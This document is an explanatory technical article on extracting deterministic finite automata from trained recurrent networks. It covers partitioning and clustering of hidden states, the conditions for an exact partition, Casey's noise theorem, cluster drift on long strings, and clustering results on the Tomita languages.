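# Extracting finite automata from recurrent networks by partitioning and clustering their hidden states

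## Background: recurrent networks, finite automata and the steps of extraction

A recurrent neural network reads a sequence one symbol at a time. After each symbol it computes a new vector of real numbers, its hidden state, which is all it retains of the symbols so far. A finite automaton also reads one symbol at a time, but its only memory is which of finitely many states it is in. A table gives the next state for each combination of current state and symbol. Automaton extraction means building a finite automaton that behaves like a trained recurrent network. The oldest method, from the early 1990s, divides the space of hidden states into finitely many regions and treats each region as one state of an automaton.

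Jacobsson (2006), in *Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks*, traces both recurrent networks and finite automata to McCulloch and Pitts, whose 1943 work on the nervous system used networks of on-off neurons to implement finite-state machines. Interest in the connection revived around 1990, for two main reasons.

One was grammatical inference, the problem of finding the rules of a language from labelled example strings. Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks*, give an example in which 10010, 00 and 111 belong to the language and 000, 100010 and 100001 do not. The rule might be to reject any string with three or more 0s in a row. A person can guess this rule by eye, but the general problem is NP-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems whose answers are quick to check. In 1991 Giles, Miller and colleagues, in *Extracting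 and Learning an Unknown Grammar with Recurrent Neural Networks*, proposed training a recurrent network on the labelled strings, extracting an automaton from it, and reading the grammar off the automaton.

The other reason was to see what a network had learned. Around 1990 Cleeremans, Elman and others ran cluster analyses on the hidden states of trained networks and found groups that seemed to match the states of the grammar behind the training data. Elman noted that cluster analysis loses the order in which the network moves from one group to the next. An automaton restores this order through its transitions. Seeing what a network had learned also mattered in practice because, as Omlin and Giles observe, people's poor understanding of the rules inside neural networks had kept the networks out of some applications.

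### Finite automata

A deterministic finite automaton (DFA) has five parts: a finite alphabet Σ, a finite set of states Q, a start state q₀, a set F of accepting states, and a transition function δ that takes a state and a symbol and returns exactly one next state. The automaton reads a string by starting in q₀ and applying δ to each symbol in turn. It accepts the string if the last state is in F and rejects it otherwise.

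The language of strings without 000 needs four states, which keep count of the 0s at the end of the string so far:

| State | What the automaton has read | Next state on 0 | Next state on 1 | Accepting? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (start) | nothing yet, or a 1 most recently | B | A | yes |
| B | one 0 at the end | C | A | yes |
| C | two 0s at the end | D | A | yes |
| D | 000 somewhere | D | D | no |

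The automaton accepts 10010, passing through the states A, A, B, C, A, B. It rejects 100010, passing through A, A, B, C, D, D, D. D is a dead state, which means no later symbol leads out of it.

A DFA for this language needs at least four states, because the empty string, 0, 00 and 000 must all end in different states. For any two of these strings, some continuation leads to acceptance after one and rejection after the other. For example, adding a 0 to 0 gives 00, which is in the language, but adding a 0 to 00 gives 000, which is not. The smallest DFA for a language is called its minimal automaton, and it is unique apart from the names of the states.

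A language is regular if some DFA recognizes it. Intuitively, this means a fixed amount of memory is enough to decide whether a string belongs to the language, however long the string is.

### Recurrent networks

In *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, Merrill and Tsilivis (2022) write the general form of a recurrent network as h′ = f(h, w). Here h is the current hidden state, a vector of d real numbers, w is the next symbol, and h′ is the next hidden state. An output rule then turns the hidden state into a decision to accept or reject. In the simple recurrent network, f(h, w) = tanh(Uh + Vx), where x is a vector that encodes the symbol and U and V are matrices of learned weights.

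This looks a lot like δ, and Jacobsson defines the two machines in parallel. Each has inputs, outputs, states, a start state, a transition function and an output function. They differ in the set of states, which is finite for the automaton and a piece of continuous space for the network. His definition doesn't include weights or training, so an extraction method that relies only on the listed parts can work on many kinds of network, provided someone can observe the hidden states.

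Most of the early experiments used second-order networks, in which the weights multiply products of a hidden-state component and an input component. The update is

Sᵢ(t+1) = g( Σⱼ,ₖ Wᵢⱼₖ Sⱼ(t) Iₖ(t) )

Here Sⱼ(t) is the value of hidden neuron j at step t, Iₖ(t) is the value of input neuron k at the same step, and g is a sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Each symbol has its own input neuron, which is 1 when that symbol is the current one and 0 otherwise. The terms for all other symbols therefore drop out of the sum, so each symbol in effect selects its own matrix of weights for computing the next hidden state from the current one. The network accepts a string if a designated hidden neuron, S₀, is above 0.5 at the end of the string.

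The indices of a weight have the same structure as an entry in a transition table, where state j and symbol k lead to state i. *Stable Encoding of Large Finite-State Automata in Recurrent Neural Networks*, a 1994 technical report by Omlin and Giles, uses this to write an automaton directly into a network. Each state has its own neuron. Whenever symbol k takes state j to a different state i, Wᵢⱼₖ is a large positive number H, so that neuron i switches on, and Wⱼⱼₖ is −H, so that neuron j switches off. A third weight, to the output neuron, is H if the new state is accepting and −H if it is rejecting. Every neuron also gets a constant input (a bias) of −H/2. With H = 6 and neuron j fully on, the next value of neuron i is g(3), about 0.95, while a neuron that receives only its bias falls to g(−3), about 0.05.

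Omlin and Giles proved that for suitable H the network and the automaton accept the same language. They also tried the construction on random automata with 10, 100 and 1,000 states. All three networks classified 1,000 test strings of length 1,000 without error once H passed a value slightly above 6.

They did not claim that training would find such an arrangement, and it does not have to. Giles and colleagues extracted a ten-state automaton from a network with six hidden neurons, which is too few for one neuron per state. In a trained network, a state generally corresponds to a pattern of values across several neurons, and extraction has to find those patterns. The second-order form seems to make learning easier. In preliminary comparisons by the same group, first-order networks (whose weights multiply hidden and input values separately) yielded the same automata but converged less often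 and more slowly.

A network with a continuous hidden state can also behave in ways that no finite automaton can match. Blair and Pollack (1995), in *Analysis of Dynamical Recognizers*, point out that second-order networks can learn non-regular languages. A finite automaton extracted from a network that has learned such a language is at best an approximation.

### The Tomita languages

The standard test cases are seven small regular languages over 0 and 1 that Tomita chose in 1982. His program, which did not use neural networks, searched heuristically through automata with up to eight states and found a recognizer for each language, according to Watrous and Kuhn in *Induction of Finite-State Automata Using Second-Order Recurrent Networks* (1991).

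| Language | Strings it contains | States in the minimal DFA | Members among the 2,047 strings of length 10 or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | only 1s: 1* | 2 | 11 |
| 2 | repetitions of 10: (10)* | 3 | 6 |
| 3 | an odd run of 1s is always followed by an even run of 0s | 5 | 652 |
| 4 | no 000 | 4 | 1,103 |
| 5 | an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s | 4 | 683 |
| 6 | the number of 0s minus the number of 1s is a multiple of 3 | 3 | 683 |
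| 7 | 0s, then 1s, then 0s, then 1s, any of them possibly absent: 0\*1\*0\*1\* | 5 | 561 |

The state counts include the dead state where there is one. Merrill and Tsilivis leave it out and treat a missing transition as an error, so their counts for languages 1, 2, 3, 4 and 7 are one lower. The member counts come from Watrous and Kuhn, whose version of language 3 forbids an odd run of 0s anywhere after an odd run of 1s. This version excludes 100110, which the more usual wording in the table allows.

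The last column matters for reading results because languages 1 and 2 are so sparse that a machine which rejected every string would be right on more than 99 per cent of the 2,047. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks*, group the languages by this kind of imbalance, with 1, 2 and 7 at one end and 5 and 6 at the other. They also give the main reason for using such small languages, which is that researchers can compare the extracted automaton directly with the correct one. Real-world data may have no correct automaton.

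### The four steps

Jacobsson, in a survey that first appeared as a review article in 2005, found four ingredients common to almost all the methods:

1. Partition the hidden-state space. Each region of the partition becomes a candidate state of the automaton.
2. Generate states by running the network. Feed it symbols and record which regions its hidden states enter and whether it accepts there.
3. Build the transitions. If symbol 0 takes the network from region 3 to region 5, the automaton gets an arrow labelled 0 from state 3 to state 5. The region that holds the network's initial hidden state becomes the start state.
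4. Minimize. A standard algorithm merges states that no continuation can tell apart, which shrinks the automaton without changing its language.

The order of the first two steps depends on the method. A grid that cuts each neuron's range into equal intervals can be set up before the network runs, but a clustering algorithm needs hidden states, so the network has to run first. Wang and colleagues therefore describe three steps, treating the collection and clustering of hidden states as one. Methods also differ in how they run the network. Some try every symbol from every region they reach, while others only record what the network does on a fixed set of strings. Minimization is the step least specific to extraction, since it works on any DFA, and some methods leave it out.

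Most of the difficulty starts with the first step. A region contains infinitely many hidden states, and the automaton treats them all as one. Suppose two hidden states fall in the same region, but symbol 0 sends one to region 5 and the other to region 6. The automaton then has two candidates for a single transition, even though the network is deterministic. This is a transition conflict. An output conflict arises when the network accepts one hidden state in a region and rejects another. *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines from Recurrent Neural Networks*, a paper from 2020, gives the same general procedure and notes that a common remedy for transition conflicts is to keep the most frequent transition. The resulting automaton is usable, but it differs from the network whenever a rarer transition would have applied.

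### Accuracy and fidelity

An extracted automaton's accuracy is how often it agrees with the language the network was meant to learn, while its fidelity is how often it agrees with the network itself, including the network's mistakes.

In an experiment by Giles and colleagues, an extracted automaton's accuracy differed from its fidelity to the networks. A program generated a random ten-state automaton, which the researchers did not look at. They trained second-order networks on the first 1,000 strings in alphabetical order, extracted automata, and chose one as their guess. It matched the hidden automaton exactly. They then tested the networks on all 65,535 strings of length 15 or less. Every network made a few errors, usually on less than 1 per cent of the strings, and the extracted automaton made none. Its accuracy was therefore 100 per cent, but its fidelity was slightly lower because it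 disagreed with each network on precisely the strings that the network misclassified.

An extracted automaton can also reproduce its network's errors. One of the networks that Watrous and Kuhn trained on language 1 correctly accepted short runs of 1s but failed on runs of nine and ten. The automaton they extracted from it accepted runs of 1s only up to a length of about eight. Language 1 contains runs of every length, so the automaton describes the language incorrectly, but it reveals a limit of the network that a score of 99.9 per cent on the test strings would have hidden.

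Accuracy and fidelity constrain each other. Wherever the automaton and the network agree, they are both right or both wrong, so their accuracies on any test set can differ by no more than the share of strings on which they disagree. If the network makes no errors, the automaton's accuracy equals its fidelity. This was the case for Merrill and Tsilivis, who extracted automata only from networks that had reached 100 per cent accuracy on held-out strings. Much of the earlier work came close to this too, and Jacobsson complained that no study he reviewed had measured fidelity separately from accuracy.

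The choice between them depends on the automaton's purpose. In grammatical inference, the network is only a tool, so an automaton that corrects the network's errors is better than one that copies them. Someone who wants to explain or check the network needs an automaton that reproduces those errors, and for that purpose Jacobsson recommends judging the automaton by its fidelity to the network.

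## When a partition gives an exact automaton

An extracted automaton has perfect fidelity when it accepts exactly the strings that the network accepts. Whether it does depends on how the partition groups the hidden states that the network can enter. Call a hidden state reachable if some finite string takes the network to it from the initial hidden state. A partition is exact if it meets two conditions:

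1. In each region, the network accepts all the reachable hidden states or rejects all of them.
2. For each region and each symbol, the symbol sends all the reachable hidden states in the region to one and the same region.

Let r(h) be the region that contains h. The second condition is that if r(h) = r(k), then r(f(h, w)) = r(f(k, w)) for every symbol w. An output conflict violates the first condition and a transition conflict violates the second, so an exact partition has no conflicts, even on untested strings.

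A network with one hidden neuron is enough to see both conditions at work. Its update is

h′ = 0.2h + 0.8x

where x is 1 for the symbol 1 and 0 for the symbol 0. It starts at h = 0 and accepts a string if h is above 0.5 at the end. (It has no sigmoid, which keeps the arithmetic simple.) The string 110, for example, takes it from 0 to 0.8, then to 0.96, then to 0.192. Since h never reaches 1, it is always below 0.2 after a 0 and always at least 0.8 after a 1. The network therefore accepts exactly the strings that end in 1.

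Cutting the range at 0.5 gives two regions, a lower one with the values up to 0.5 and an upper one with the values above it. This partition is exact because the network rejects everything in the lower region and accepts everything in the upper one, and because from either region, symbol 0 leads to the lower region and symbol 1 to the upper.

If we move the cut to 0.9, the lower region contains both 0 and 0.8. This creates an output conflict, because the network rejects at 0 and accepts at 0.8. It also creates a transition conflict, because symbol 1 sends 0 to 0.8, which is still in the lower region, but sends 0.8 to 0.96, which is in the upper region. An extraction method that uses 0 to represent the lower region produces an automaton that never leaves its start state and rejects every string. If the method uses 0.8 instead, the automaton accepts every string.

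The partition only has to be correct for reachable hidden states. A cut at 0.3 puts 0.4 in the upper region, although the network would reject there, but this is harmless because no string leads to 0.4. *DTRNN based on sigmoid units*, a textbook treatment of discrete-time recurrent networks, requires a symbol to send every point of a region into the right next region, whether or not the network ever reaches that point. It allows parts of the space to belong to no region, so the stretch between 0.2 and 0.8 could stay unassigned. This stricter requirement is often easier to check, since the set of reachable hidden states can be very complicated.

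### Why the two conditions are enough

The usual steps turn an exact partition into an automaton with one state for each region that contains a reachable hidden state. The first condition ensures that all reachable hidden states in a region give the same decision to accept or reject, and the second ensures that they give the same transitions. Let h₀ be the network's initial hidden state.

After reading any string, the automaton is in the region that contains the network's hidden state. The proof is by induction on the length of the string.

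- For the empty string, the network is at h₀ and the automaton is in r(h₀).
- Suppose the claim holds for a string s, after which the network is at h and the automaton is in r(h). The next symbol w takes the network to f(h, w). The automaton moves to the region that w leads to from any reachable hidden state in r(h). Since h is one of these, that region is r(f(h, w)), and the claim holds for s followed by w.

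So when the string ends, the automaton's state is the region that contains the network's final hidden state, and the automaton accepts exactly when the network does. Blair and Pollack give essentially this proof for networks that read 0s and 1s.

The argument holds for strings of any length, because the next region is correct wherever the hidden state lies in its current region, and so errors don't accumulate. The regions don't have to be compact or even connected, provided the two conditions hold.

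### Exact partitions and the minimal automaton

An exact partition doesn't have to give the smallest automaton. The Myhill-Nerode theorem, a standard result in automata theory, determines how its regions relate to the states of the minimal automaton.

Two strings u and v are Nerode-equivalent with respect to a language L if, for every string z, uz and vz are either both in L or both outside it. This relation sorts all strings into classes. *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* states the theorem that L is regular if and only if the number of classes is finite, and that in this case the minimal automaton has exactly one state per class.

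Suppose a partition is exact and the strings u and v lead the network into the same region. The automaton is then in the same state after both, so for every string z it accepts both uz and vz or rejects both. The network agrees with the automaton, so u and v are Nerode-equivalent. All strings that lead to the same region therefore belong to one Nerode class, although a class may be divided among several regions. This makes an exact partition at least as fine as the minimal automaton's states.

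The example network's language has two classes, the strings that end in 1 and all the others. Four ways of cutting its range compare as follows:

| Cuts | Strings that lead to each region, from lowest to highest | Conflicts | Resulting automaton |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | not ending in 1; ending in 1 | none | two states, minimal |
| 0.9 | not ending in 11; ending in 11 | output conflict; transition conflict on 1 | wrong if a single hidden state represents the lower region |
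| 0.5 and 0.9 | not ending in 1; ending in a single 1; ending in 11 | none | three states, correct; minimization leaves two |
| 0.18 and 0.5 | not ending in 1 or in 110; ending in 110; ending in 1 | transition conflict on 0 | correct, however one resolves the conflict |

The cut at 0.9 produces the right number of regions, two, but it is in the wrong place. Adding a cut at 0.5 fixes the partition but creates an unnecessary state.

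The last row shows that extra cuts can also break an exact partition. With a cut at 0.18, symbol 0 sends 0.8 to 0.16 and 0.96 to 0.192, which are now in different regions. The automaton is still correct because both regions belong to the class of strings that don't end in 1, so later decisions are the same whichever region it enters. In general, if no region mixes two Nerode classes, the automaton is correct however one resolves the transition conflicts, because every candidate for the next state belongs to the correct class. The two conditions are therefore sufficient but not necessary for perfect fidelity.

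Tino, Horne and colleagues, in *Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* (1995), call two hidden states equivalent if the network produces the same outputs on every string when started from either one. When the network behaves exactly like some finite-state machine, grouping equivalent hidden states reduces its infinite state space to a finite machine, identical to the minimal one except for the names of its states. So every network that recognizes a regular language has an exact partition, and the practical problem is finding it.

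Blair and Pollack describe a procedure that would find a partition giving an exact automaton if one could calculate with the regions exactly. It starts with two regions, one containing all accepted hidden states and the other all rejected ones, which is the coarsest partition without output conflicts. It then splits each region according to where symbols 0 and 1 lead from it, and repeats until no transition conflicts remain. On the one-neuron network it stops immediately, because the partition at 0.5 has no conflicts.

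They also applied it, on a fine lattice of points, to a network with two hidden neurons that had learned Tomita language 4 (no 000). The first division separated accepted from rejected hidden states. The second split off the accepted hidden states that a 0 would send into the rejecting region, which are those where the string so far ends in 00. The third split off those that a 0 would send into this new region. The resulting four regions had no conflicts and matched the four states of the minimal automaton.

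### Why contraction helps

The one-neuron network is easy to partition because reading a symbol brings hidden states closer together. If two states are a distance d apart, reading the same symbol leaves them 0.2d apart, since the term 0.8x cancels. An update that multiplies every distance by at most some fixed c below 1 is called a contraction. It maps a small region to a smaller set, which is less likely to straddle a boundary.

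Besides having small images, the regions need boundaries that lie in gaps between reachable hidden states. The cut at 0.18 does not. After a 1, the hidden state lies between 0.8 and 1, and symbol 0 maps this interval to the one from 0.16 to 0.2, which the cut splits. Suppose instead that any two reachable hidden states in the same region are at most d apart, and any two in different regions are more than cd apart. A symbol brings two hidden states from the same region to within cd of each other, so they must land in the same region, and no transition conflicts can occur. With the cut at 0.5, hidden states in the same region are less than 0.2 apart, so their images are less than 0.04 apart, while the gap between the regions is at least 0.6.

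Most networks cannot be expected to contract everywhere, though, because contraction shrinks the differences that earlier symbols make to the hidden state. After n more symbols, the example network retains at most 0.2ⁿ of any earlier difference. This works for a language in which only the last symbol matters. But a network that checks whether a string contains an even number of 1s has to keep two hidden states apart through any number of 0s, so it needs contraction within each region but not between regions. Blair and Pollack found that the updates of their trained networks were generally not contractions.

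In some architectures, the regions are hard to keep apart. *Metric Automata Theory* (2025) concludes that Mamba, a recent recurrent architecture, has no state space that piecewise-linear boundaries can separate in the way needed to recognize languages like parity (whether the number of 1s is even or odd).

Training can encourage contraction. In *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers*, Ginn, Palmer and Hulden (2026) train a simple recurrent network and extract a transducer, a finite-state machine that writes an output string as it reads. They add to the training objective a penalty on the spectral norm of the network's weight matrices, which is the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. They expected a smaller norm to make the hidden states settle around fixed points, and they report that extraction became more robust. The penalty encourages a smaller norm but doesn't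 force it below 1. A strict limit could well hurt in one of their tasks, in which the network reads grammatical tags such as "third person singular" before the word and has to remember them until the end.

### Casey's theorem

Contraction makes exact partitions more likely. In the other direction, Casey (1996) proved in *The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation, with Application to Recurrent Neural Networks* that any network that reliably performs a finite-state computation must organize its hidden-state space to mimic the states of the minimal automaton. For each state of that automaton, there is a set of hidden states from which the network behaves as the automaton does from that state. These sets don't overlap, each includes its own boundary, and each has a nonempty interior, so it contains more than isolated points.

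Tino and colleagues explain that Casey defines "reliably" by replacing the network's exact path through the space with all the paths that stay within some fixed distance ε of it. Every such path has to end in an accepting set if the string belongs to the language and in a rejecting set if it doesn't. Casey also requires these two sets to be closed, meaning that they include their boundaries. The definition considers nearby paths because a digital computer rounds every number, and only solutions that survive the rounding are useful.

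The one-neuron network meets a requirement of this kind. Suppose noise shifts the hidden state by up to ε after every symbol. Each update shrinks the existing error to a fifth of its size, so the total error stays below ε(1 + 0.2 + 0.04 + …) = 1.25ε. Without noise, every reachable hidden state is at least 0.3 away from the threshold of 0.5. The network therefore makes no mistakes on strings of any length if ε is below 0.24.

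Noise also explains why the number of states must be finite. If each hidden state may be off by up to ε in any direction, all the points within ε of it must lead to the same later decisions. Each Nerode class therefore occupies at least a ball of radius ε. Balls for different classes cannot overlap, so a bounded space has room for only finitely many. For example, a single sigmoid neuron has values between 0 and 1 without noise. With noise of up to 0.1, its values range from −0.1 to 1.1 and each class needs an interval of length 0.2, so the neuron can distinguish at most six classes. Because the number of classes is finite, the language must be regular by the Myhill-Nerode theorem. Casey stated as a corollary that networks with noise in their hidden states can perform only finite-state computations. His first proof contained an error because it relied on a more general version of a theorem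 than the one he had stated. Casey (1998), in *Correction to Proof That Recurrent Neural Networks Can Robustly Recognize Only Regular Languages*, supplied the general version and a correct proof.

Tino and colleagues point out that, without the assumption about noise, the set of hidden states equivalent to a given one may have no margin around some of its points, because the set is defined by infinitely many restrictions, one for each possible string. An arbitrarily small disturbance at such a point can make the network fail.

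The kind of noise also matters. Casey's noise is bounded, whereas Gaussian noise is occasionally very large. Maass and Sontag, in *Analog neural nets with Gaussian or other common noise distributions*, proved that recurrent networks with Gaussian noise cannot recognize many regular languages. To recognize parity, for example, the network has to preserve one bit from the beginning of the string to the end. If each step has even a small chance of flipping that bit, it will be useless after a long enough string.

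The most useful consequence for extraction is that, according to Tino and colleagues, Casey showed that a grid of finitely many equal cubes can always cover the sets of equivalent hidden states without ambiguity. This is possible because closed sets in a bounded space that don't overlap have some smallest gap g between them. If the d hidden neurons range from 0 to 1 and the grid divides each range into q intervals, the longest distance within a cube is √d/q. Once this is less than g, no cube can touch two of the sets. With three neurons and a gap of 0.3, six intervals per neuron are enough. Such a grid may still have transition conflicts, but only of the harmless kind that the cut at 0.18 produced.

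The theorem applies to networks that already perform the computation reliably, and it doesn't show that training will produce one. It gives no value for g, so nobody can use it to calculate the right q in advance. It also doesn't guarantee that any particular clustering method will find the right sets. The sets can have awkward shapes or consist of several pieces, so an algorithm such as k-means, which assigns each hidden state to the nearest of k centres, can split one set and merge parts of two others even when k is correct. Tino and colleagues found connected regions with simple shapes in their small experiments, but Blair and Pollack extracted a seven-state automaton from a network whose hidden states formed no visible clusters.

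The link between noise and exactness has experimental support. *Stability of Internal States in Recurrent Neural Networks Trained on Regular Languages* (2020) added noise to the hidden neurons during training. In the resulting networks, a symbol sent all the points of one cluster into a single cluster, which is the second condition for an exact partition.

### What a finite sample can settle

Both conditions must hold across all reachable hidden states, and there are usually infinitely many. Two hidden states are enough to refute a condition. For example, the empty string and the string 1 lead the one-neuron network to the states 0 and 0.8, which rules out the cut at 0.9. But testing any number of strings without finding a conflict doesn't prove that the next string won't produce one.

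Suppose the update in the example and the cut at 0.5 stay the same, but the network accepts only if h is above 0.5 and below 0.9999. Five 1s in a row bring h to at most 0.99975, while six bring it to at least 0.99993, so the network now rejects strings that end in six or more 1s. Someone who tries all 63 strings of length 5 or less will find no conflict and will extract the same two-state automaton as before, which agrees with the network on all of those strings but wrongly accepts 111111.

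A proof requires reasoning about whole regions. For the original network, the proof is one line long because symbol 0 maps the entire interval from 0 to 1 into the interval from 0 to 0.2, and symbol 1 maps it into the interval from 0.8 to 1. Larger networks rarely allow such a simple proof. Blair and Pollack approximated the hidden states of their two-neuron networks by lattices of up to 500 × 500 points and checked whether the size of the automaton stayed the same as the lattice became finer. They describe the outcome as strong empirical evidence rather than a formal proof, since each step rounds the hidden state to the nearest lattice point.

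*Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* (Marzouk and de la Higuera, 2020) proves that no algorithm can decide, in every case, whether a certain kind of recurrent language model is equivalent to a given weighted or probabilistic automaton. These language models assign a weight to each string instead of accepting or rejecting it. The proof applies to networks that use the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with 0, and calculate with unlimited precision. Such networks can simulate any computer program. The result doesn't rule out a proof of equivalence for an individual network, and the paper leaves sigmoid and tanh networks for later work.

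Testing a finite set of strings can be conclusive if one knows a bound on the number of states in the network's minimal automaton. Two DFAs with m and n states that accept different languages disagree on some string of length m + n − 2 or less. The altered network's minimal automaton has seven states, so anyone who knew this could compare the network with the two-state automaton on all strings of length 7 or less, and would find the error at length 6.

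## Whether trained hidden states form clusters

Extraction by clustering assumes that a trained network's hidden states gather into groups, and that these groups correspond to the states of an automaton. Casey's theorem supports part of this, but only for networks that already work reliably under noise, and it allows the groups to have any shape. Whether ordinary training produces usable groups is a matter for experiment. The assumption combines three claims that need separate evidence:

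- The hidden states are separable if simple boundaries, such as planes, can keep apart those that belong to different states of the minimal automaton.
- They form compact clusters if they lie in dense groups with gaps between them, so that an algorithm can find the groups without knowing the automaton.
- The clusters match the minimal automaton one to one if each of its states has exactly one cluster.

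Hidden states can be separable without forming clusters. If they are spread evenly along a line, a cut at the right point can divide them correctly, but there is no gap to mark where to cut.

Compact clusters can also outnumber the automaton's states. In the one-neuron network with the update h′ = 0.2h + 0.8x, the hidden states form two clusters, one between 0 and 0.2 and one between 0.8 and 1, which match the two states of the minimal automaton. Each of these consists of two smaller clusters 0.04 wide, giving one for each combination of the last two symbols. Those consist of clusters 0.008 wide, one for each combination of the last three symbols. An algorithm set to find four clusters will find four real ones, even though the automaton needs only two states.

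### Clusters that merge on long strings

Zeng, Goodman and Smyth (1993), in *Self-Clustering Recurrent Networks*, watched clusters form during training. They trained second-order networks with four or five hidden neurons on Tomita languages 1, 4, 5 and 7 and on a model of a vending machine. For language 4 (strings without 000), they trained a network with four hidden neurons on 100 random strings of length 15 or less. At several stages of training, they plotted the value of the output neuron S₀ against that of another hidden neuron, with one point for every symbol of every string.

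By epoch 52, when training had succeeded, the points formed well-separated clusters. As the network read a string, its hidden state jumped from cluster to cluster, much as an automaton moves between states. Zeng and colleagues saw clusters form in every network they trained, and used k-means to extract correct automata.

They then gave the same network strings of up to 50 symbols. The hidden states stayed in the original clusters at first but gradually drifted away along S-shaped curves, until the clusters became indistinguishable. The points in the middle of the plot came from steps after the fifteenth, beyond the length of any training string. Of 15 networks, 14 behaved like this. (The count leaves out the vending machine, which accepts every long string.)

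Zeng and colleagues attribute the drift to the use of continuous values for discrete states. A single neuron is enough to show how this can go unnoticed in training. Suppose the neuron has to stay high while the network reads a run of 0s, and each 0 updates it by

h′ = g(8h − 5.1)

where g is the sigmoid function. If the neuron starts at 0.95, it is at 0.83 after 15 steps, 0.79 after 20, 0.47 after 25 and 0.01 after 28. If it starts at 0.05, it drops below 0.01 and stays there. After 28 steps, the two cases look the same.

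Changing the constant from −5.1 to −5 prevents this. The neuron's value then settles at about 0.90 and stays there however long the run is, because 0.90 is a stable fixed point, which means the update maps it to itself and brings nearby values closer to it. With −5.1 there is no such point, and the update always returns slightly less than its input, so the value falls slowly at first and then quickly.

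These two neurons are hard to distinguish by training on short strings. Zeng and colleagues stopped training once the error on every string was below 0.2, and both neurons would stay within 0.2 of a target of 1 for the full 15 steps.

When Zeng and colleagues took a trained network and rounded each hidden value to 0 or 1 before feeding it back, accuracy on the training set fell from 100 to 85 per cent, because the hidden states had not clustered around those values. They therefore built thresholds into the training. Das and Mozer (1993), in *A Unified Gradient-Descent/Clustering Architecture for Finite State Machine Induction*, added a clustering step that quantizes the hidden states as the network learns.

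Noise during training can also produce stable clusters. *Stability of Internal States in Recurrent Neural Networks Trained on Regular Languages* explains the effect by the shape of the tanh function, which is steep near zero and almost flat at the extremes. Noise changes a neuron's output much less on the flat parts, so training pushes the active neurons towards −1 or 1. The flat slope also shrinks other small errors. When the researchers moved a network's hidden state away from a cluster, it returned to a cluster centre within a few symbols. On Tomita language 3, the networks trained on strings of at most 100 symbols but made no errors on strings of a million symbols, while an LSTM (a common recurrent network with gates that control its memory) began to fail at around 300,000.

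Some architectures cannot correct drift in this way. In an affine update, the network multiplies the hidden state by a matrix A and adds a vector, and both depend only on the current symbol. An error e in the hidden state becomes Ae, whatever the hidden state is. A must preserve the difference between any two states the network has to keep apart, so it also preserves any error in the same direction. *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics* (2026) proves that affine networks, including state-space models and linear attention, have this limitation. In its experiments, the states stayed readable only while the spread within each class was small compared with the distance between classes.

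A network may have learned the right automaton even when its hidden-state clusters blur. *The Automaton Underneath* (2026) studies linear recurrent networks that fit strings of the training length but fail on longer ones. Setting the weights of the added input vector to zero, without retraining, restored exact results on longer strings in 18 of 20 runs on parity and three permutation-based tasks. Hidden states collected from long strings can therefore fail to show structure that is present in the weights.

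### Comparing clusters with the true states

In *On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden State Vectors and Semantic Ground Truth*, Muškardin, Tappler and colleagues (2023) tested whether each cluster corresponds to a state of the automaton, which a plot of two neurons cannot show. They used 59 regular languages: Tomita languages 3, 5 and 7, two other examples from the literature, and 54 generated at random. The minimal automata had up to 12 states. Some were Moore machines, which give one of several outputs in each state instead of only accepting or rejecting.

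They trained four kinds of network on each language: simple recurrent networks with tanh, simple recurrent networks with ReLU, LSTMs, and GRUs (a simpler gated design). They trained each kind at three sizes, with two runs per size, for a total of 1,416 networks. The training strings had 1 to 15 symbols. The analysis covers the 1,350 networks that reached at least 80 per cent accuracy on test strings.

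The researchers ran the network and the minimal automaton side by side on 2,000 validation strings. After each symbol, they recorded the network's hidden state and labelled it with the automaton's state. This gave about 10,000 different labelled hidden states per network. They gave the clustering algorithms only the hidden states and used the labels afterwards to check the clusters.

Their measure of error is the ambiguity of a cluster, based on entropy:

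ambiguity = −Σ p(s) log p(s)

Here p(s) is the share of the cluster's hidden states that belong to automaton state s, and the base of the logarithm is the number of states in the automaton. The ambiguity is 0 if all the hidden states in the cluster belong to the same automaton state and 1 if they are spread evenly over all the automaton states. If the automaton has four states, a cluster with 90 hidden states from one and 10 from another has an ambiguity of about 0.23. The weighted ambiguity is the average over all clusters, weighted by their size, and a clustering is perfect if it is 0.

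Muškardin and colleagues first tested separability with two linear classifiers trained with the labels, linear discriminant analysis and logistic regression. They then tried four clustering algorithms. K-means requires the number of clusters in advance. DBSCAN joins points that have enough neighbours within a radius ε, and OPTICS is a variant that depends less on the choice of radius. Mean shift moves cluster centres towards the densest points within a distance set by the bandwidth. In the table, n is the number of states in the minimal automaton and α is the bandwidth that the software estimated.

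| Method | Setting | Average number of clusters or classes | Average weighted ambiguity | Perfect results among 1,350 networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear discriminant analysis | sees labels | 8 | 0.009 | 1,003 |
| Logistic regression | sees labels | 8 | 0.004 | 1,235 |
| K-means | k = n | 8.5 | 0.40 | 49 |
| K-means | k = 4n | 33 | 0.07 | 432 |
| K-means | k = 8n | 67 | 0.02 | 783 |
| DBSCAN | ε = 0.5 | 200 | 0.18 | 368 |
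| DBSCAN | ε = 1.5 | 99 | 0.05 | 639 |
| OPTICS | default | 156 | 0.13 | 16 |
| Mean shift | α | 1.4 | 0.88 | 84 |
| Mean shift | α/2 | 37 | 0.07 | 373 |
| Mean shift | α/4 | 136 | 0.01 | 1,296 |
| Mean shift | α/8 | 391 | 0.005 | 1,331 |

Logistic regression classified every sampled hidden state correctly in 91 per cent of the networks, which is strong evidence for separability. But the classifiers used the true labels, which nobody has when extracting an unknown automaton.

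The evidence for compact clusters is weaker and depends on the settings. With its default bandwidth, mean shift usually put almost all the hidden states into one cluster. With an eighth of that bandwidth, its results look nearly perfect, but it produced an average of 391 clusters, and more than 1,400 in one case, from a sample of only about 2,500 hidden states. A cluster with a single point has an ambiguity of 0 whatever the network has learned, so Muškardin and colleagues discount this result. K-means with k = 8n is more informative because it grouped about 10,000 hidden states into 67 clusters on average and was still perfect for 58 per cent of the networks. In the worst case, though, its weighted ambiguity was 0.67.

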